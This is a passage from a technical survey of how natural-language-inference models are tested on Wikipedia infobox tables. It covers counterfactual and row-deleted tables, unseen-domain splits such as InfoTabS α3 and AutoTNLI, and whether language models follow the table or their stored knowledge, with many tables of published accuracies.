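Moving the number the other way may or may not flip the label. *Bridesmaids* doesn't run for over two and a half hours either. Halving or doubling the number usually flipped the label, and the researchers corrected the remaining cases by hand. The program could also turn an entailment into a contradiction by substituting a random name of the same type. An expert wrote all the edits that turn a contradiction into an entailment, and nobody edited neutral hypotheses.

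This produced 2,891 edited hypotheses from α1, of which 1,203 keep their label and 1,688 flip it. RoBERTa-large scored 68.9% on the originals, 69.6% on edits that keep the label and 51.5% on edits that flip it. The hypothesis-only model scored 63.5%, 60.3% and 31.0% on the same three sets. New names and numbers alone therefore did not lower the full model's accuracy, which fell only when the correct answer changed, as it had on α2.

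### Deleting rows

If the Length row is missing, nothing in the table supports or rules out a running time of 46 minutes, so a model that had answered "entailment" or "contradiction" should switch to "neutral". Removing the Producer row should not change the answer. To find out which rows mattered, Gupta and colleagues had crowd workers mark the relevant rows for all 7,200 pairs in the development and test sets. In 82.4% of cases, at least three of five workers marked the same rows.

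The table shows how often RoBERTa-large gave an answer on α1 that the deletion could not justify, in per cent:

| Answer before the deletion | Relevant rows deleted | Irrelevant row deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 75.4 | 5.1 |
| Contradiction | 77.0 | 5.9 |
| Neutral | 8.4 | 3.9 |

The model failed to switch to neutral about three times in four, and mostly kept its original answer. The results on α2 and α3 are similar.

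The researchers also worked backwards, treating a row as one the model used if deleting it changed the model's answer. For 4,600 entailments and contradictions, they compared these rows with the ones the workers had marked:

| Rows the model used | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| All the relevant rows | 27% |
| Some of the relevant rows | 21% |
| Only irrelevant rows | 6% |
| No rows | 46% |

The model labelled 70% of these pairs correctly. From the published breakdown, its accuracy was about 78% when it used all the relevant rows and 71% when it used none of them, so accuracy alone is a poor guide to whether the model used them.

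The 46% may overstate how often the model ignored the table. The original answer remains correct after a row is deleted if another row supports the same conclusion, or if another row contradicts a different part of the hypothesis. Most neutral hypotheses in InfoTabS concern things the table never covered, so the model had probably seen few ordinary claims about running times that were neutral because a row was missing. It may have used the row when it was present and relied on the wording of the hypothesis when it was not.

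Deleting an irrelevant row probably changes some of the model's answers just by rearranging the table, so those changes don't show that the model had been using the row. Shuffling the rows, which removes no information, changed 9.3% of its answers on α1 and 13.6% on α3.

### Tables that contradict the world

Changing a value in the table avoids the problem of missing evidence, because the table still shows whether the hypothesis is true. Gupta and colleagues made two kinds of counterfactual table (a table whose contents are false in the real world).

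In the first kind, the label stays the same. A program swaps the Length rows of *Breakfast in America* and *Bridesmaids*, along with the hypotheses about length. The album's table now gives 125 minutes, which contradicts the hypothesis that the album runs for over three hours. The program can also swap titles, so that a table headed *Bridesmaids* entails that *Bridesmaids* is a 46-minute pop album.

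In the second kind, the hypothesis stays the same and the label flips. Three annotators made these tables by hand, 942 from α1 and 885 from the training data. Accuracies, in per cent and without neutral examples, were:

| | Original | Label kept | Label flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| α1, with the table | 72.0 | 69.7 | 44.0 |
| α1, hypothesis only | 60.9 | 58.2 | 27.7 |
| Training data, with the table | 94.4 | 78.5 | 48.7 |
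| Training data, hypothesis only | 99.9 | 82.2 | 0.1 |

The last row shows the mechanism in isolation. The hypothesis-only model had memorised the training labels, so it got nearly every original right and nearly every flipped version wrong.

The full model's 44.0% on α1 is poor but above chance, since the model could also answer "neutral" and guessing among three labels would give 33.3%. The entailment-or-contradiction classifier's 43.8% on α2 was below the 50% expected from guessing between two labels. Some of the full model's errors also come from incorrect labels, since the annotators' own cross-check found only 86.6% of the labels correct.

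Each flipped table has an original, so we can calculate contrast consistency, the share of pairs in which the model gets both versions right. RoBERTa-large got only the original right in 44.9% of pairs and only the flipped version right in 17.9%. It got both right, and so changed its answer correctly when the label changed, in about 27% of pairs. This is below the 32% expected if the two successes were independent, and close to the 27% of pairs in which the model used all the relevant rows.

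### The TabPert case study

Automatic swaps can produce impossible tables, such as one in which a person dies before being born. Jain, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *TABPERT*, describe a browser-based tool that shuffles values between tables automatically and then lets people repair the result, edit the hypotheses and record which rows matter. They tried it on 47 tables from α1, with 423 pairs. The plan was to make three altered versions of each table:

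- In version A, the annotator changes the table so that entailments and contradictions swap labels, and leaves those hypotheses alone.
- In version B, the annotator flips the labels by editing the hypotheses, and changes the table if necessary.
- In version C, the annotator writes new hypotheses that need similar reasoning.

The finished set has 109 altered tables and 982 pairs, mostly from versions A and B. In one example, the film *Flatliners* cost $26 million and earned $61.3 million, which entails that it made over double its cost. The annotator changed the figures to $85 million and $140.7 million, and RoBERTa-large still predicted "entailment".

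The model's overall accuracy fell from 78.9% on the originals to 61.3% on the altered pairs. People scored 84.8% on the originals and 85.8% on the altered pairs, so the changes didn't make the task harder for them. The gap between the model and people grew from 6 points to 25.

The annotators recorded how they made each edit. Where they flipped the label by changing only the table, accuracy fell from 79.1% to 46.1%. Where they changed only the hypothesis, it fell from 75.7% to 58.3%. On entirely new hypotheses, accuracy rose from 70.3% to 75.7%, though there were only 74 of these.

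Table edits also caused the larger drop in the probes of Gupta and colleagues, as premise edits had for BERT on the SNLI pairs that Kaushik and colleagues collected. The drops, in points, are:

| | Hypothesis edited | Premise edited |
|---|---|---|
| BERT on revised SNLI pairs | 16.1 | 36.1 |
| RoBERTa-large, hypothesis and table probes | 17.5 | 28.0 |
| RoBERTa-large, TabPert | 17.4 | 33.0 |

On SNLI, the workers changed some of the cues when they rewrote hypotheses. Such changes explain less in the second row, where the hypothesis-only model did almost as badly on flipped hypotheses (31.0%) as on flipped tables (27.7%). But many of those hypothesis edits inserted a random name or doubled a number, and a model can reject such a sentence simply because the new name or number isn't in the table.

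The drop is largest on SNLI, where stored knowledge can't explain it because the premises describe anonymous people in photographs, about whom a model has no facts to recall. Stored knowledge could in principle account for the larger drop on tables, since only the table edits contradict real facts.

### Three ways to miss the evidence

A model can fail on an edited table because it ignores the table, because it reads the wrong row, or because it prefers a fact stored during pre-training. Most edits don't tell these failures apart:

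| Edit | Ignores the table | Reads the wrong row | Prefers stored knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the relevant row | Same answer | Same answer | Same answer |
| Flip the label by changing the relevant value | Same answer | Same answer | Same answer |
| Delete an irrelevant row | Same answer | Answer may change | Same answer |
| Change value and hypothesis together, keeping the label | Same answer | Answer may change | Entailment becomes contradiction |

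Only the last two rows separate them. Results from deleting irrelevant rows suggest that RoBERTa-large relied entirely on the wrong rows in about 6% of pairs, compared with 46% in which no single row mattered. When Jain and colleagues gave the model only the relevant rows, its accuracy on the altered pairs rose from 61.3% to 65.9%, another sign that it had been relying on the wrong rows. But its accuracy on the original pairs fell from 78.9% to 74.1%, so the irrelevant rows had apparently helped there, possibly by providing cues that matched the label.

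To estimate the role of stored knowledge, Gupta and colleagues looked for α1 pairs in which the full model got the original right and the flipped version wrong, while the hypothesis-only model got the original wrong. In these pairs, 11.8% of the total, the wording of the hypothesis doesn't seem to explain the full model's correct answer, so they suggest that the answer came from pre-training. In another 33.1%, the full model showed the same pattern but the hypothesis-only model got the original right, so the wording of the hypothesis alone could explain the full model's error on the flipped version.

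The 11.8% is weak evidence of stored knowledge. The hypothesis-only model is also built on RoBERTa-large, so it should often have recalled the same facts. Reading the wrong row would produce the same pattern, as would some of the incorrect labels.

Edited tables that keep their original label are a better test of whether the model relies on pre-trained knowledge. A model that relied on it over the table should reject the claim that *Bridesmaids* is a pop album, even though the edited table entails it. On α1, the full model's accuracy was only 2.3 points lower on such tables than on the originals, and the hypothesis-only model's was 2.7 points lower. If the full model had often used pre-trained knowledge instead of the table, its accuracy should have fallen much more. Gupta and colleagues conclude that it relied on both hypothesis artefacts and pre-trained knowledge, but their figures support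 the first claim much more strongly than the second.

### Large language models and stored facts

The balance may be different for large language models. A model prompted without fine-tuning on a dataset has had less opportunity to learn the habits of the dataset's writers, but it has learned far more facts. *Explicit Inductive Inference using Large Language Models* (2024) distinguishes hypothesis-only bias, which comes from artefacts in a dataset, from attestation bias, a tendency to accept a hypothesis because the pre-training text supports it.

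*Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks* (2023) tests for attestation bias by replacing the premise with a random one, so that "entailment" is never the correct answer. The models still answered "entailment" more often for hypotheses they had judged true when asked about them alone.

Deletion tests on tables show a smaller effect. In *FREB-TQA* (2024), a benchmark of questions about tables, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 answered 42.1% of the questions on Wikipedia tables correctly. It still answered 16.5% correctly without the relevant cells and 7.0% without any table. On tables from financial reports, the scores were 36.2%, 1.7% and 0%. The difference may be due to the model's familiarity with Wikipedia. It may also arise because the relevant cells in the financial tables are all numbers, which are hard to guess, while 70% of those in the Wikipedia tables are not numbers.

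*Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 300 claims that professional fact-checkers had investigated, with the relevant evidence removed and only unrelated passages left. The models still reached a verdict on 7–14% of the claims. That is far better than RoBERTa-large, which failed to switch to neutral in three quarters of cases, though the tasks are very different. A model can also do well on such a test by rarely giving a verdict. With the evidence present, a 27-billion-parameter model judged 156 claims correctly and a smaller one from the same family judged 186. The larger models declined to decide far more often and were no more accurate when they did decide.

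Counterfactual tables test whether a model follows the evidence it is given. In *Exploring the Robustness of Language Models for Tabular Question Answering*, Bhandari, Xing and colleagues (2024) replaced the answer in Wikipedia tables with another plausible value, for example changing the first venue of the Asian Games to Beijing. The larger models' average score fell from 36% to 21%. Replacing the answer with a meaningless string lowered the score further, to 14%. Models are evidently less likely to use a cell's value when it looks strange, as well as when it conflicts with what they learned in training.

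Kulkarni, Dixit and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Symbolic Integration for Robust Temporal Tabular Reasoning*, used infoboxes about athletes and had a useful control. In one condition, the model read the table and reasoned step by step. In the other, it saw only the names and types of the columns and wrote a database query, which a program then ran. The percentages of correct answers were:

| | Real tables | Counterfactual tables | Drop |
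|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, reading the table | 69.9 | 48.5 | 21.4 |
| GPT-4o, writing a query | 71.6 | 68.7 | 3.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, reading the table | 66.5 | 55.8 | 10.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, writing a query | 65.3 | 65.1 | 0.2 |

Accuracy dropped only slightly when the models wrote queries, which suggests that the counterfactual questions weren't much harder in themselves. The models lost accuracy mainly when they had to read the altered values. Writing a query avoids the problem but doesn't solve it, since the model never sees a value that could conflict with its memory.

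Both of those models are now old. Wang and Liu (2026), in *The Table Says Otherwise*, tested newer ones, though mostly small versions, on 214 matched questions about a football database. The altered database has different capitals, stadiums, birthplaces and so on. Some questions need one cell, others need the model to link several tables, and the hardest also require it to sort, count or compare records. Each entry gives accuracy on the real database and then on the altered one, in per cent:

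| | One cell | Linked tables | Sorting and comparing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 98.4 / 100.0 | 94.9 / 88.6 | 94.6 / 89.2 |
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 100.0 / 100.0 | 94.9 / 84.8 | 77.0 / 58.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 98.4 / 96.7 | 89.9 / 69.6 | 66.2 / 55.4 |

These models made almost no errors when copying a false value from a cell, but they lost accuracy when they had to carry it through further steps. On the 74 hardest questions, GPT-5.4-Mini's accuracy dropped by 18.9 points, or 14 questions, which is more than chance would usually produce. Gemini's dropped by 5.4 points, which is only four questions. Wang and Liu read the explanations and found that models often justified their changed answers with real-world facts. Wang and Liu did not count how many wrong answers matched the real database or test the models without tables, so it is unclear how much of the drop comes from stored knowledge.

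The same conflict arises when premises are written as plain sentences. *Flying Pigs, FaR and Beyond* (Joishy, Balappanawar and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 language models on six reasoning datasets, with instructions to use only the premises. Accuracy averaged 72% when the conclusion agreed with real-world knowledge and 58% when it did not. When the researchers had the models judge first whether the conclusion was true in reality and then whether it followed from the premises, the gap shrank from 14 points to 7 and overall accuracy rose by 4 points. Much of the gap therefore seems to come from confusing the two questions, since the models could often make the inference after answering the first.

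On their own benchmark, Joishy and colleagues found that adding steps to an argument barely affected the gap. The form of the argument mattered much more. The gap was small for simple "if A, then B" arguments and exceeded 30 points for some that involve negation. This doesn't fit well with the football results, where the gap tended to grow as the questions became more complex. But the more complex football questions also gave the model more tables, so the number of reasoning steps may not explain the larger gaps.

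## How are test sets with unseen domains or keys built, and what do they reveal?

The edited tables still describe albums, films and people, the same subjects as the training data. An unseen-domain split tests the model on tables about other subjects. If a model has learned that claims about awards are usually neutral for musicians, that rule won't help it with tables about train lines. An unseen-key split tests the model on rows whose keys don't appear in the training data.

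"Unseen" refers only to the data for the task. RoBERTa had certainly met diseases and festivals during pre-training.

### How α3 was made

To build α3, Gupta and colleagues chose 200 more Wikipedia tables from new categories and had crowd workers write hypotheses about them in the usual way. Diseases make up 20% of the tables, festivals 17%, bus and train lines 15%, and exams 8%. The rest cover air crashes, bridges, smartphones and many smaller categories.

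The separation is not perfect, since "Element" and "Car" appear in the category lists for both α3 and the other splits. The list for the other splits combines the training, development, α1 and α2 tables, so the training tables may not include any elements or cars. The overlap is too small to matter much, as elements make up 5% of α3 and cars less than 3%. Even if RoBERTa-large did as well on all of these tables as on α1, leaving them out would lower its α3 accuracy by less than a point. Some other α3 categories, such as festivals, smartphones and stations, are similar to categories in the other splits, such as events, products and airports.

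The keys differ much more clearly:

| | α1 | α2 | α3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct keys | 466 | 332 | 409 |
| Keys that also occur in training | 312 (67%) | 273 (82%) | 94 (23%) |
| Average rows per table | 8.8 | 8.8 | 13.1 |

A third of the keys in the ordinary test set, α1, are also unseen, though α3 has more of them. These figures count each key once, however many tables it occurs in, so they don't give the share of rows with an unseen key.

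A key seen in training can also have a different meaning in a new domain. Minhas, Shankhdhar and colleagues (2022), in *XINFOTABS*, translated the dataset into nine other languages and found that "Length" needed different French words for a film's running time and an object's size. A model that has learned the key from tables about albums and films could misread it in a table about a bridge.

### What else changes along with the topic

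α3 tables are about half as long again as the others, and the hypotheses call for different kinds of reasoning. Three graduate students sorted 160 pairs from the development set, which resembles α1, and 160 from α3. Kumar and colleagues give the counts for entailments and contradictions, some of which are below. One pair can count under several headings.

| Kind of reasoning | Development set | α3 |
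|---|---|---|
| Knowledge and common sense | 55 | 28 |
| Time | 44 | 26 |
| Combining several rows | 37 | 27 |
| Numbers | 18 | 28 |
| Simple lookup | 4 | 10 |

Across all three labels, a hypothesis needed an average of 2.32 kinds of reasoning in the development set and 1.79 in α3. People scored 4.7 points lower on α3 than on α1, although the lower reasoning count would suggest an easier set. They probably struggled with unfamiliar subjects or loosely worded hypotheses, which a count of reasoning types does not capture.

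The model's drop on α3 is stable across different subsets of the training data, though it could have several causes. In *Is My Model Using the Right Evidence?*, Gupta and colleagues trained RoBERTa-large five times, leaving out a different fifth of the training data each time. The five trained models averaged 72.4% on α1 and 61.8% on α3, with a standard deviation of 1.4 points on each.

### Rows that the model never reads

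One of those causes is RoBERTa's input limit of 512 tokens (words or pieces of words). A long table written out as sentences can exceed this limit, and the text beyond it is lost.

Neeraja, Gupta and Srikumar (2021), in *Incorporating External Knowledge to Enhance Tabular Reasoning*, give an example from α3. The table for fluorine has more than thirty rows, and the row with its discovery date, 1810, is near the end. The hypothesis puts the discovery in the 18th century, so the correct label is "contradiction". RoBERTa-large received only part of the table and answered "neutral", which was correct for that part. When the researchers kept only the four rows most similar to the hypothesis, the model answered correctly. Fluorine is an element, one of the two categories in both lists, so the error is a poor example of failure on a new topic.

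Neeraja and colleagues tried this pruning as one of four changes, each added to the previous ones. The accuracies, in per cent, were:

| Model after each change | α1 | α2 | α3 | Drop from α1 to α3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 74.9 | 65.6 | 64.9 | 9.9 |
| More grammatical sentences for the rows | 75.3 | 66.5 | 64.3 | 11.0 |
| Training on MultiNLI before InfoTabS | 78.3 | 71.9 | 66.8 | 11.5 |
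| Only the four closest rows | 78.1 | 70.9 | 69.0 | 9.2 |
| Dictionary or Wikipedia definitions of keys | 78.4 | 72.0 | 70.0 | 8.4 |

Pruning raised accuracy on α3 by 2.2 points and slightly lowered it on the other two sets, as expected if α3's long tables were losing useful rows. However, when pruning was the only change made to the original model, α3 accuracy stayed at 64.9%. Neeraja and colleagues suggest that pruning also removed irrelevant rows whose patterns the model had been using, which would have cancelled the benefit. In both cases, most of the drop remains after the tables are cut to a length the model can read.

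The definitions were meant to help with unfamiliar keys. They added 1.1 points on α3 and just as much on α2, where 82% of the keys occur in training, so explaining new keys can't be the whole reason for the gain. The method also sometimes chose the wrong definition. For the "Born" row in a table about Julius Caesar, it supplied a dictionary entry for the physicist Max Born.

### Neutral hypotheses in a new domain

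α2 and α3 lower RoBERTa-large's accuracy by nearly the same amount, but the errors fall on different labels. These are the changes in its F1 scores from α1, in points, with the tables written as paragraphs:

| | α2 | α3 |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | −17.6 | −9.4 |
| Contradiction | −7.7 | −8.2 |
| Neutral | +2.5 | −11.8 |

The neutral label was the easiest on α1 and dropped the most on α3. The pattern is the same when the tables are lists of keys and values, where neutral dropped by 13.1 points.

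The two-stage system of Kumar and colleagues separates the errors more cleanly. At the first stage, which picks out the neutral hypotheses, always answering "not neutral" would score 66.7%. At the second, which separates entailment from contradiction, guessing would score 50%. Kumar and colleagues built the system with RoBERTa-base and again with the smaller ALBERT-base:

| | α1 | α3 | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
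| Neutral or not, RoBERTa-base | 82.94 | 73.17 | 9.8 |
| Neutral or not, ALBERT-base | 78.61 | 67.78 | 10.8 |
| Entailment or contradiction, RoBERTa-base | 73.58 | 70.58 | 3.0 |
| Entailment or contradiction, ALBERT-base | 69.42 | 61.00 | 8.4 |

At the first stage, RoBERTa-base lost more than half its lead over the trivial answer, and ALBERT-base lost nearly all of its own lead. At the second stage, RoBERTa-base lost only 3 points, which is within the margin of error for 1,200 examples. On α2, by contrast, the second stage failed and the first did slightly better than on α1.

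ALBERT-base lost 8.4 points at the second stage, so RoBERTa-base's result may not hold for other models. Training RoBERTa-base on all of the InfoTabS data instead of 5% of it reduced its drop at the second stage from 8.0 points to 3.0, but increased its drop at the first stage from 7.5 to 9.8. More examples about albums and people helped the model tell true from false in new domains, but helped it recognise neutral hypotheses mainly in the domains it was trained on.

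This has several plausible explanations. To recognise that a table leaves something out, the model has to identify roughly what each row covers, which is harder with unfamiliar keys. The cues for "neutral" may also be tied to the topic. One neutral hypothesis in the development set claims that the band Jefferson Starship "won many awards for its music", and a model could learn to treat such claims as neutral without checking the table. Missing rows also make a checkable claim look neutral, as with fluorine. The published scores don't show how much each of these contributes.

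### AutoTNLI's categories, keys and value types

A generated dataset gives researchers more control over what is new. Kumar and colleagues made AutoTNLI from InfoTabS tables in 11 categories, adding five counterfactual versions of each table. Experts wrote 660 sentence templates for 134 keys, including one for whether a person died before or after a certain year. A program filled the blanks with values from the table to make entailments, and with random values from other tables to make contradictions. This produced 1.48 million hypotheses for 10,182 tables, with no neutral hypotheses. An expert checked about 1,300 of the pairs and agreed with 99.4% of their labels.

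They then divided the data in four ways that leave something unseen:

- For random categories, they assigned whole categories to training, development or test at random.
- For hard categories, they trained a model on one category at a time and tested it on each of the others. They counted how often each category's accuracy fell below 80%, with the aim of testing on those that failed most. The test set has organisations, festivals and universities.
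- For unseen keys, they divided the keys at random, so that the test hypotheses concern keys reserved for the test set.
- For unseen value types, they grouped keys by the kind of value they take and again measured transfer from one group to another. Training covers web addresses, events, kinds of person, skills and products, while the test set covers dates, organisations and locations.

Two further splits vary only the sentences that express the table. One uses similar sentences for training and testing. The other uses paraphrases in the test set, so "is a graduate of" might replace "earned his degree from".

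The table gives the accuracy of RoBERTa-base in per cent after training on each AutoTNLI split, after training on the hypotheses alone, and after training on InfoTabS instead:

| Test set | AutoTNLI | Hypothesis only | InfoTabS |
|---|---|---|---|
| No paraphrase | 90.06 | 66.47 | 65.15 |
| Paraphrased tables | 89.38 | 66.86 | 65.12 |
| Unseen keys | 82.39 | 58.82 | 65.41 |
| Random categories | 78.74 | 53.74 | 66.17 |
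| Hard categories | 77.94 | 55.10 | 63.86 |
| Unseen value types | 74.94 | 56.36 | 63.66 |

Paraphrasing the tables lowered the score by less than a point, but new keys lowered it by nearly 8 points and new categories by 11 or 12. The last column serves as a control: the model trained on InfoTabS scored between 63.7% and 66.2% on all six test sets, which suggests that they are about equally difficult. The losses in the first column therefore come mostly from what each split keeps out of training.

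Holding a key out of training also holds out its templates, so the test set has unfamiliar sentence patterns in the hypotheses as well as unfamiliar rows. The hypothesis-only score falls from 66.5% to 58.8%. With random categories it falls to 53.7%, close to chance.

The full model's drop evidently reflects some lost ability to read the table as well as lost cues. Its lead over the hypothesis-only model is nearly the same without paraphrasing (23.6 points) as with random categories (25.0), but the hypothesis-only score is 66.5% in the first case and 53.7% in the second. The lead therefore closes 70% of the gap to a perfect score without paraphrasing, but only 54% with random categories and 43% with unseen value types. If the model worked out some labels from the table and guessed the rest from cues, as in the rough calculation for InfoTabS, these percentages are the shares it worked out,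 and it worked out fewer labels in new categories.

The split with hard categories was barely more difficult than the random one. The published transfer scores suggest that this is because the hardest categories were not used for testing. Scores for albums, cities, and sports and events fell below 80% most often, in all ten tests for each category. Kumar and colleagues put albums and sports in the training set and cities in the development set. Scores for organisations, which they used for testing, fell below 80% in six of ten tests.

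Those scores also show that how well a model transfers between two domains depends on the direction. A model trained on universities scored 76.3% on books, but one trained on books scored 53.8% on universities. A model trained on people scored 91.0% on books. Without knowing the training domains, a reader therefore can't tell much about how hard an unseen-domain test set will be.

Some value types are harder than others even when a model is trained and tested on the same type. Dates had the lowest such score, 85.9%, and models trained on other types scored 55–63% on dates. Putting dates in the test set therefore made it harder, both because dates are difficult in themselves and because training on other types transfers poorly to them.

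AutoTNLI's categories include festivals, the second-largest group in α3. A model trained on all of AutoTNLI has therefore seen festivals, so its α3 score no longer measures performance only on unseen domains.

### MultiNLI's unseen genres

A change of domain does not always lower accuracy. MultiNLI's training data and matched test set come from fiction, government documents, the magazine *Slate*, telephone calls and travel guides. Its mismatched test set comes from the 9/11 Commission's report, face-to-face conversations, fundraising letters, non-fiction books and short articles on language. RoBERTa-large scored 89.0% on the matched set and 88.99% on the mismatched one.

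Williams and colleagues found that the weaker models of 2017 were almost equally accurate on the training genres and on unseen genres, but they expected a difference to emerge as models fitted the training genres better. RoBERTa-large is nearly 17 points more accurate than the best of those models, and the difference has still not appeared.

In the 2017 results, accuracy varied much more between individual genres than between seen and unseen genres as groups. The best model scored 67.9% on *Slate*, which was in its training data, and 74.7% on the letters, which were not.

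Several unseen genres closely resemble training genres. When Williams and colleagues trained a simple model on telephone calls alone, it scored nearly a point higher on face-to-face conversations than on telephone calls. The writers' instructions came in five versions, and three of the five unseen genres used the same version as a training genre.

Training on several genres probably helps as well. On each training genre, the best simple model was the one trained on that genre. Training on five genres at once may prepare a model for a sixth in a way that training on one does not.

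### From sentences to tables

The same RoBERTa-large model, trained on MultiNLI, scored 53.8% on α1, 35 points below its score on either MultiNLI test set. α1 differs from MultiNLI in its topic, writers, instructions and form of premise, so the cause of the drop is unclear.

Sentence datasets allow a partial separation of topic from writing procedure. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2018), in *Testing the Generalization Power of Neural Network Models Across NLI Benchmarks*, trained models on SNLI or MultiNLI and tested them on each other's data and on SICK. SICK takes its sentences from descriptions of images and videos, much as SNLI does, but a program constructed the pairs. SNLI and MultiNLI differ in genre and share a writing procedure. The accuracies for BERT, in per cent, were:

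| Trained on | Same dataset | The other of the two | SICK |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 90.4 | 75.5 | 56.9 |
| MultiNLI | 84.0 | 80.4 | 55.0 |

Scores fall by 33.5 points from SNLI to SICK, which has roughly the same subject matter, but by only 14.9 points from SNLI to MultiNLI, which uses the same procedure for making pairs. How people or programs make the pairs therefore seems to matter more than the subject.

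The size of the loss also depends on which score is used as the baseline. BERT trained on MultiNLI scored 80.4% on SNLI, only 3.6 points below its score on MultiNLI. But SNLI is an easier dataset, and BERT trained on SNLI scored 10 points higher on it.

Part of the drop in accuracy on SICK comes from a difference in labelling conventions. In one SICK pair, the first sentence describes a child running over fallen leaves and the second describes a child lying on a road covered with dead leaves. BERT predicted "contradiction", which is right under SNLI's convention that both sentences describe the same scene. SICK labels the pair "neutral", since there could be two children. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis suggest that SICK uses a narrower notion of contradiction. A model retrained on SICK would learn this convention without getting any better at inference.

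The awkward sentences used to represent table rows do little harm to a model that has been trained on tables. The standard template turns the founding date of the New York Stock Exchange into "The Founded of New York Stock Exchange are May 17, 1792", but when Neeraja and colleagues wrote better sentences, a model trained on InfoTabS gained only 0.4 points on α1. Grammar could matter more to a model that has seen only ordinary prose.

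InfoTabS is also harder than MultiNLI. About 49% of its development examples need world knowledge or common sense, compared with 26% in MultiNLI. People agreed with the intended labels on 84% of α1 examples, which is lower than RoBERTa-large's score on MultiNLI.

Familiarity with the writers' cues may account for much of the rest. RoBERTa-large trained on InfoTabS hypotheses without the tables scored 60.5% on α1, higher than the MultiNLI model, which was given the whole table and had been trained on far more inference examples. On α2, where the writers' cues are misleading, the MultiNLI model scored 7 points higher.

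### What a domain drop can be blamed on

Models trained only on sentences offer a check on α3 itself. For such a model, albums and diseases are equally absent from the table data it trained on, because there were none. If α3 were hard only because its domains are missing from InfoTabS's training set, these models should do about as well on it as on α1. Gupta and colleagues tested RoBERTa-large with the whole table and with only the rows closest in wording to the hypothesis. The accuracies, in per cent, were:

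| Training data | Rows shown | α1 | α3 | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | All | 53.6 | 46.0 | 7.5 |
| MultiNLI | All | 53.8 | 47.3 | 6.6 |
| SNLI | Closest one | 47.5 | 46.4 | 1.1 |
| MultiNLI | Closest one | 44.7 | 44.0 | 0.7 |
| InfoTabS | All | 74.9 | 64.9 | 9.9 |
| InfoTabS | Closest three | 70.4 | 61.3 | 9.1 |
| InfoTabS | Closest one | 65.3 | 52.6 | 12.7 |

With whole tables, the sentence-trained models lost about 7 points on α3 but showed no such loss on α2. α3 is therefore harder even for models that never trained on the other domains. The most likely reason is the length of its tables, since the loss almost disappears when the models get only one row. However, their accuracy was already low by then, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

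The model trained on InfoTabS still lost 9 points when given only three rows, which are too few to strain the input limit, so length doesn't explain its drop. With one row it lost more, perhaps because the right row is harder to pick from a longer table. This model had learned the writers' cues, which are less useful on α3, where hypothesis-only accuracy is about 12 points lower than on α1. Two models can therefore have similar drops for different reasons.

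Whatever its cause, a drop on α3 is good evidence that accuracy on α1 overstates how well a model will handle tables about new subjects. It is much weaker evidence of shortcuts than a drop on α2, because longer tables, unfamiliar keys and more disputed labels can all lower the score of a model that uses no shortcuts. The absence of a drop doesn't rule out shortcuts either, since MultiNLI's hypothesis-only classifiers did nearly as well on the unseen genres as on the familiar ones.

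Measuring the effect of topic alone would require testing two models on the same α3 tables, one trained on α1's domains and the other on α3's. But InfoTabS has no training tables for most of α3's domains.

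## Does higher held-out accuracy bring higher accuracy on these tests?

On InfoTabS it generally has. Gupta and colleagues compared RoBERTa-large with RoBERTa-base, BERT-base and a support vector machine (SVM), a much simpler classifier that here sees only which words and pairs of adjacent words occur. With the tables written as paragraphs, the four models rank in the same order on all three test sets (accuracies in per cent, drops in points):

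| | α1 | α2 | α3 | Drop on α2 | Drop on α3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | 59.2 | 46.4 | 41.3 | 12.7 | 17.9 |
| BERT-base | 63.5 | 52.6 | 48.2 | 11.0 | 15.4 |
| RoBERTa-base | 67.0 | 56.9 | 55.4 | 10.1 | 11.6 |
| RoBERTa-large | 74.9 | 65.6 | 64.9 | 9.3 | 9.9 |

RoBERTa-large scores 11.3 points higher than BERT-base on α1, 13.0 on α2 and 16.8 on α3, so the better model also loses less on the harder sets.

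A model that had only become better at using the writers' cues would gain on α1 and gain little, or even lose, on α2. The hypothesis-only versions of the four models suggest that something else improved. They all score between 60.5% and 63.5% on α1, and RoBERTa-large has the lowest score. The models evidently learn the cues about equally well and differ in what they get from the table. Subtracting each hypothesis-only score from the same model's score with the table gives, in points:

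| | α1 | α2 | α3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | −1.4 | 0.6 | −4.6 |
| BERT-base | 0.1 | 2.9 | −2.3 |
| RoBERTa-base | 4.2 | 6.2 | 4.6 |
| RoBERTa-large | 14.4 | 17.3 | 16.1 |

BERT-base gained almost nothing from the table on α1. RoBERTa-large trained with randomly swapped tables scored 65.1% there, compared with BERT-base's 63.5%. It also matched BERT-base on α2 and beat it by 2 points on α3. One model can therefore outrank another without ever seeing the right table, and testing on the harder sets doesn't necessarily correct the ranking.

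### Later gains on InfoTabS

Neeraja and colleagues made four changes to RoBERTa-large's input and training, which together raised accuracy by 6.4 points on α2 and 5.1 on α3. The gain was again smallest on the ordinary test set, α1, at 3.5 points.

Most of this came from training on MultiNLI first. Without any of the other changes, that step gave 78.4% on α1, 71.7% on α2 and 67.6% on α3. The full system has the same held-out accuracy (α1) but is 2.5 points better on α3.

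In *Enhancing Tabular Reasoning with Pattern Exploiting Training*, Shankarampeta, Gupta and Zhang (2022) changed the task so that the model read the table, a blank and the hypothesis, and filled the blank with "Yes", "Maybe" or "No". This resembles RoBERTa's pre-training, in which RoBERTa learned to restore missing words. During training they also hid words from the text, and the model learned to restore them if the label was entailment and to avoid them otherwise.

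When the model received only the four rows closest to the hypothesis, this method added 1.7 points on α1, 2.1 on α2 and 2.6 on α3. With whole tables, it added 1.6 points on α1 and 1.4 on α2 but lost 0.5 on α3.

The same researchers edited hypotheses from α1 and the development set in several ways. The next table compares ordinary fine-tuning with two versions of their method, one that hides random pieces of words and one that hides whole words. Each model saw the eight closest rows, and accuracies are in per cent:

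| Test set | Ordinary fine-tuning | Random pieces hidden | Whole words hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| α1 | 76.6 | 78.1 | 78.9 |
| Hypothesis paraphrased | 70.6 | 72.3 | 73.2 |
| Number changed | 56.1 | 57.8 | 62.0 |
| Negation added | 53.7 | 58.1 | 53.3 |
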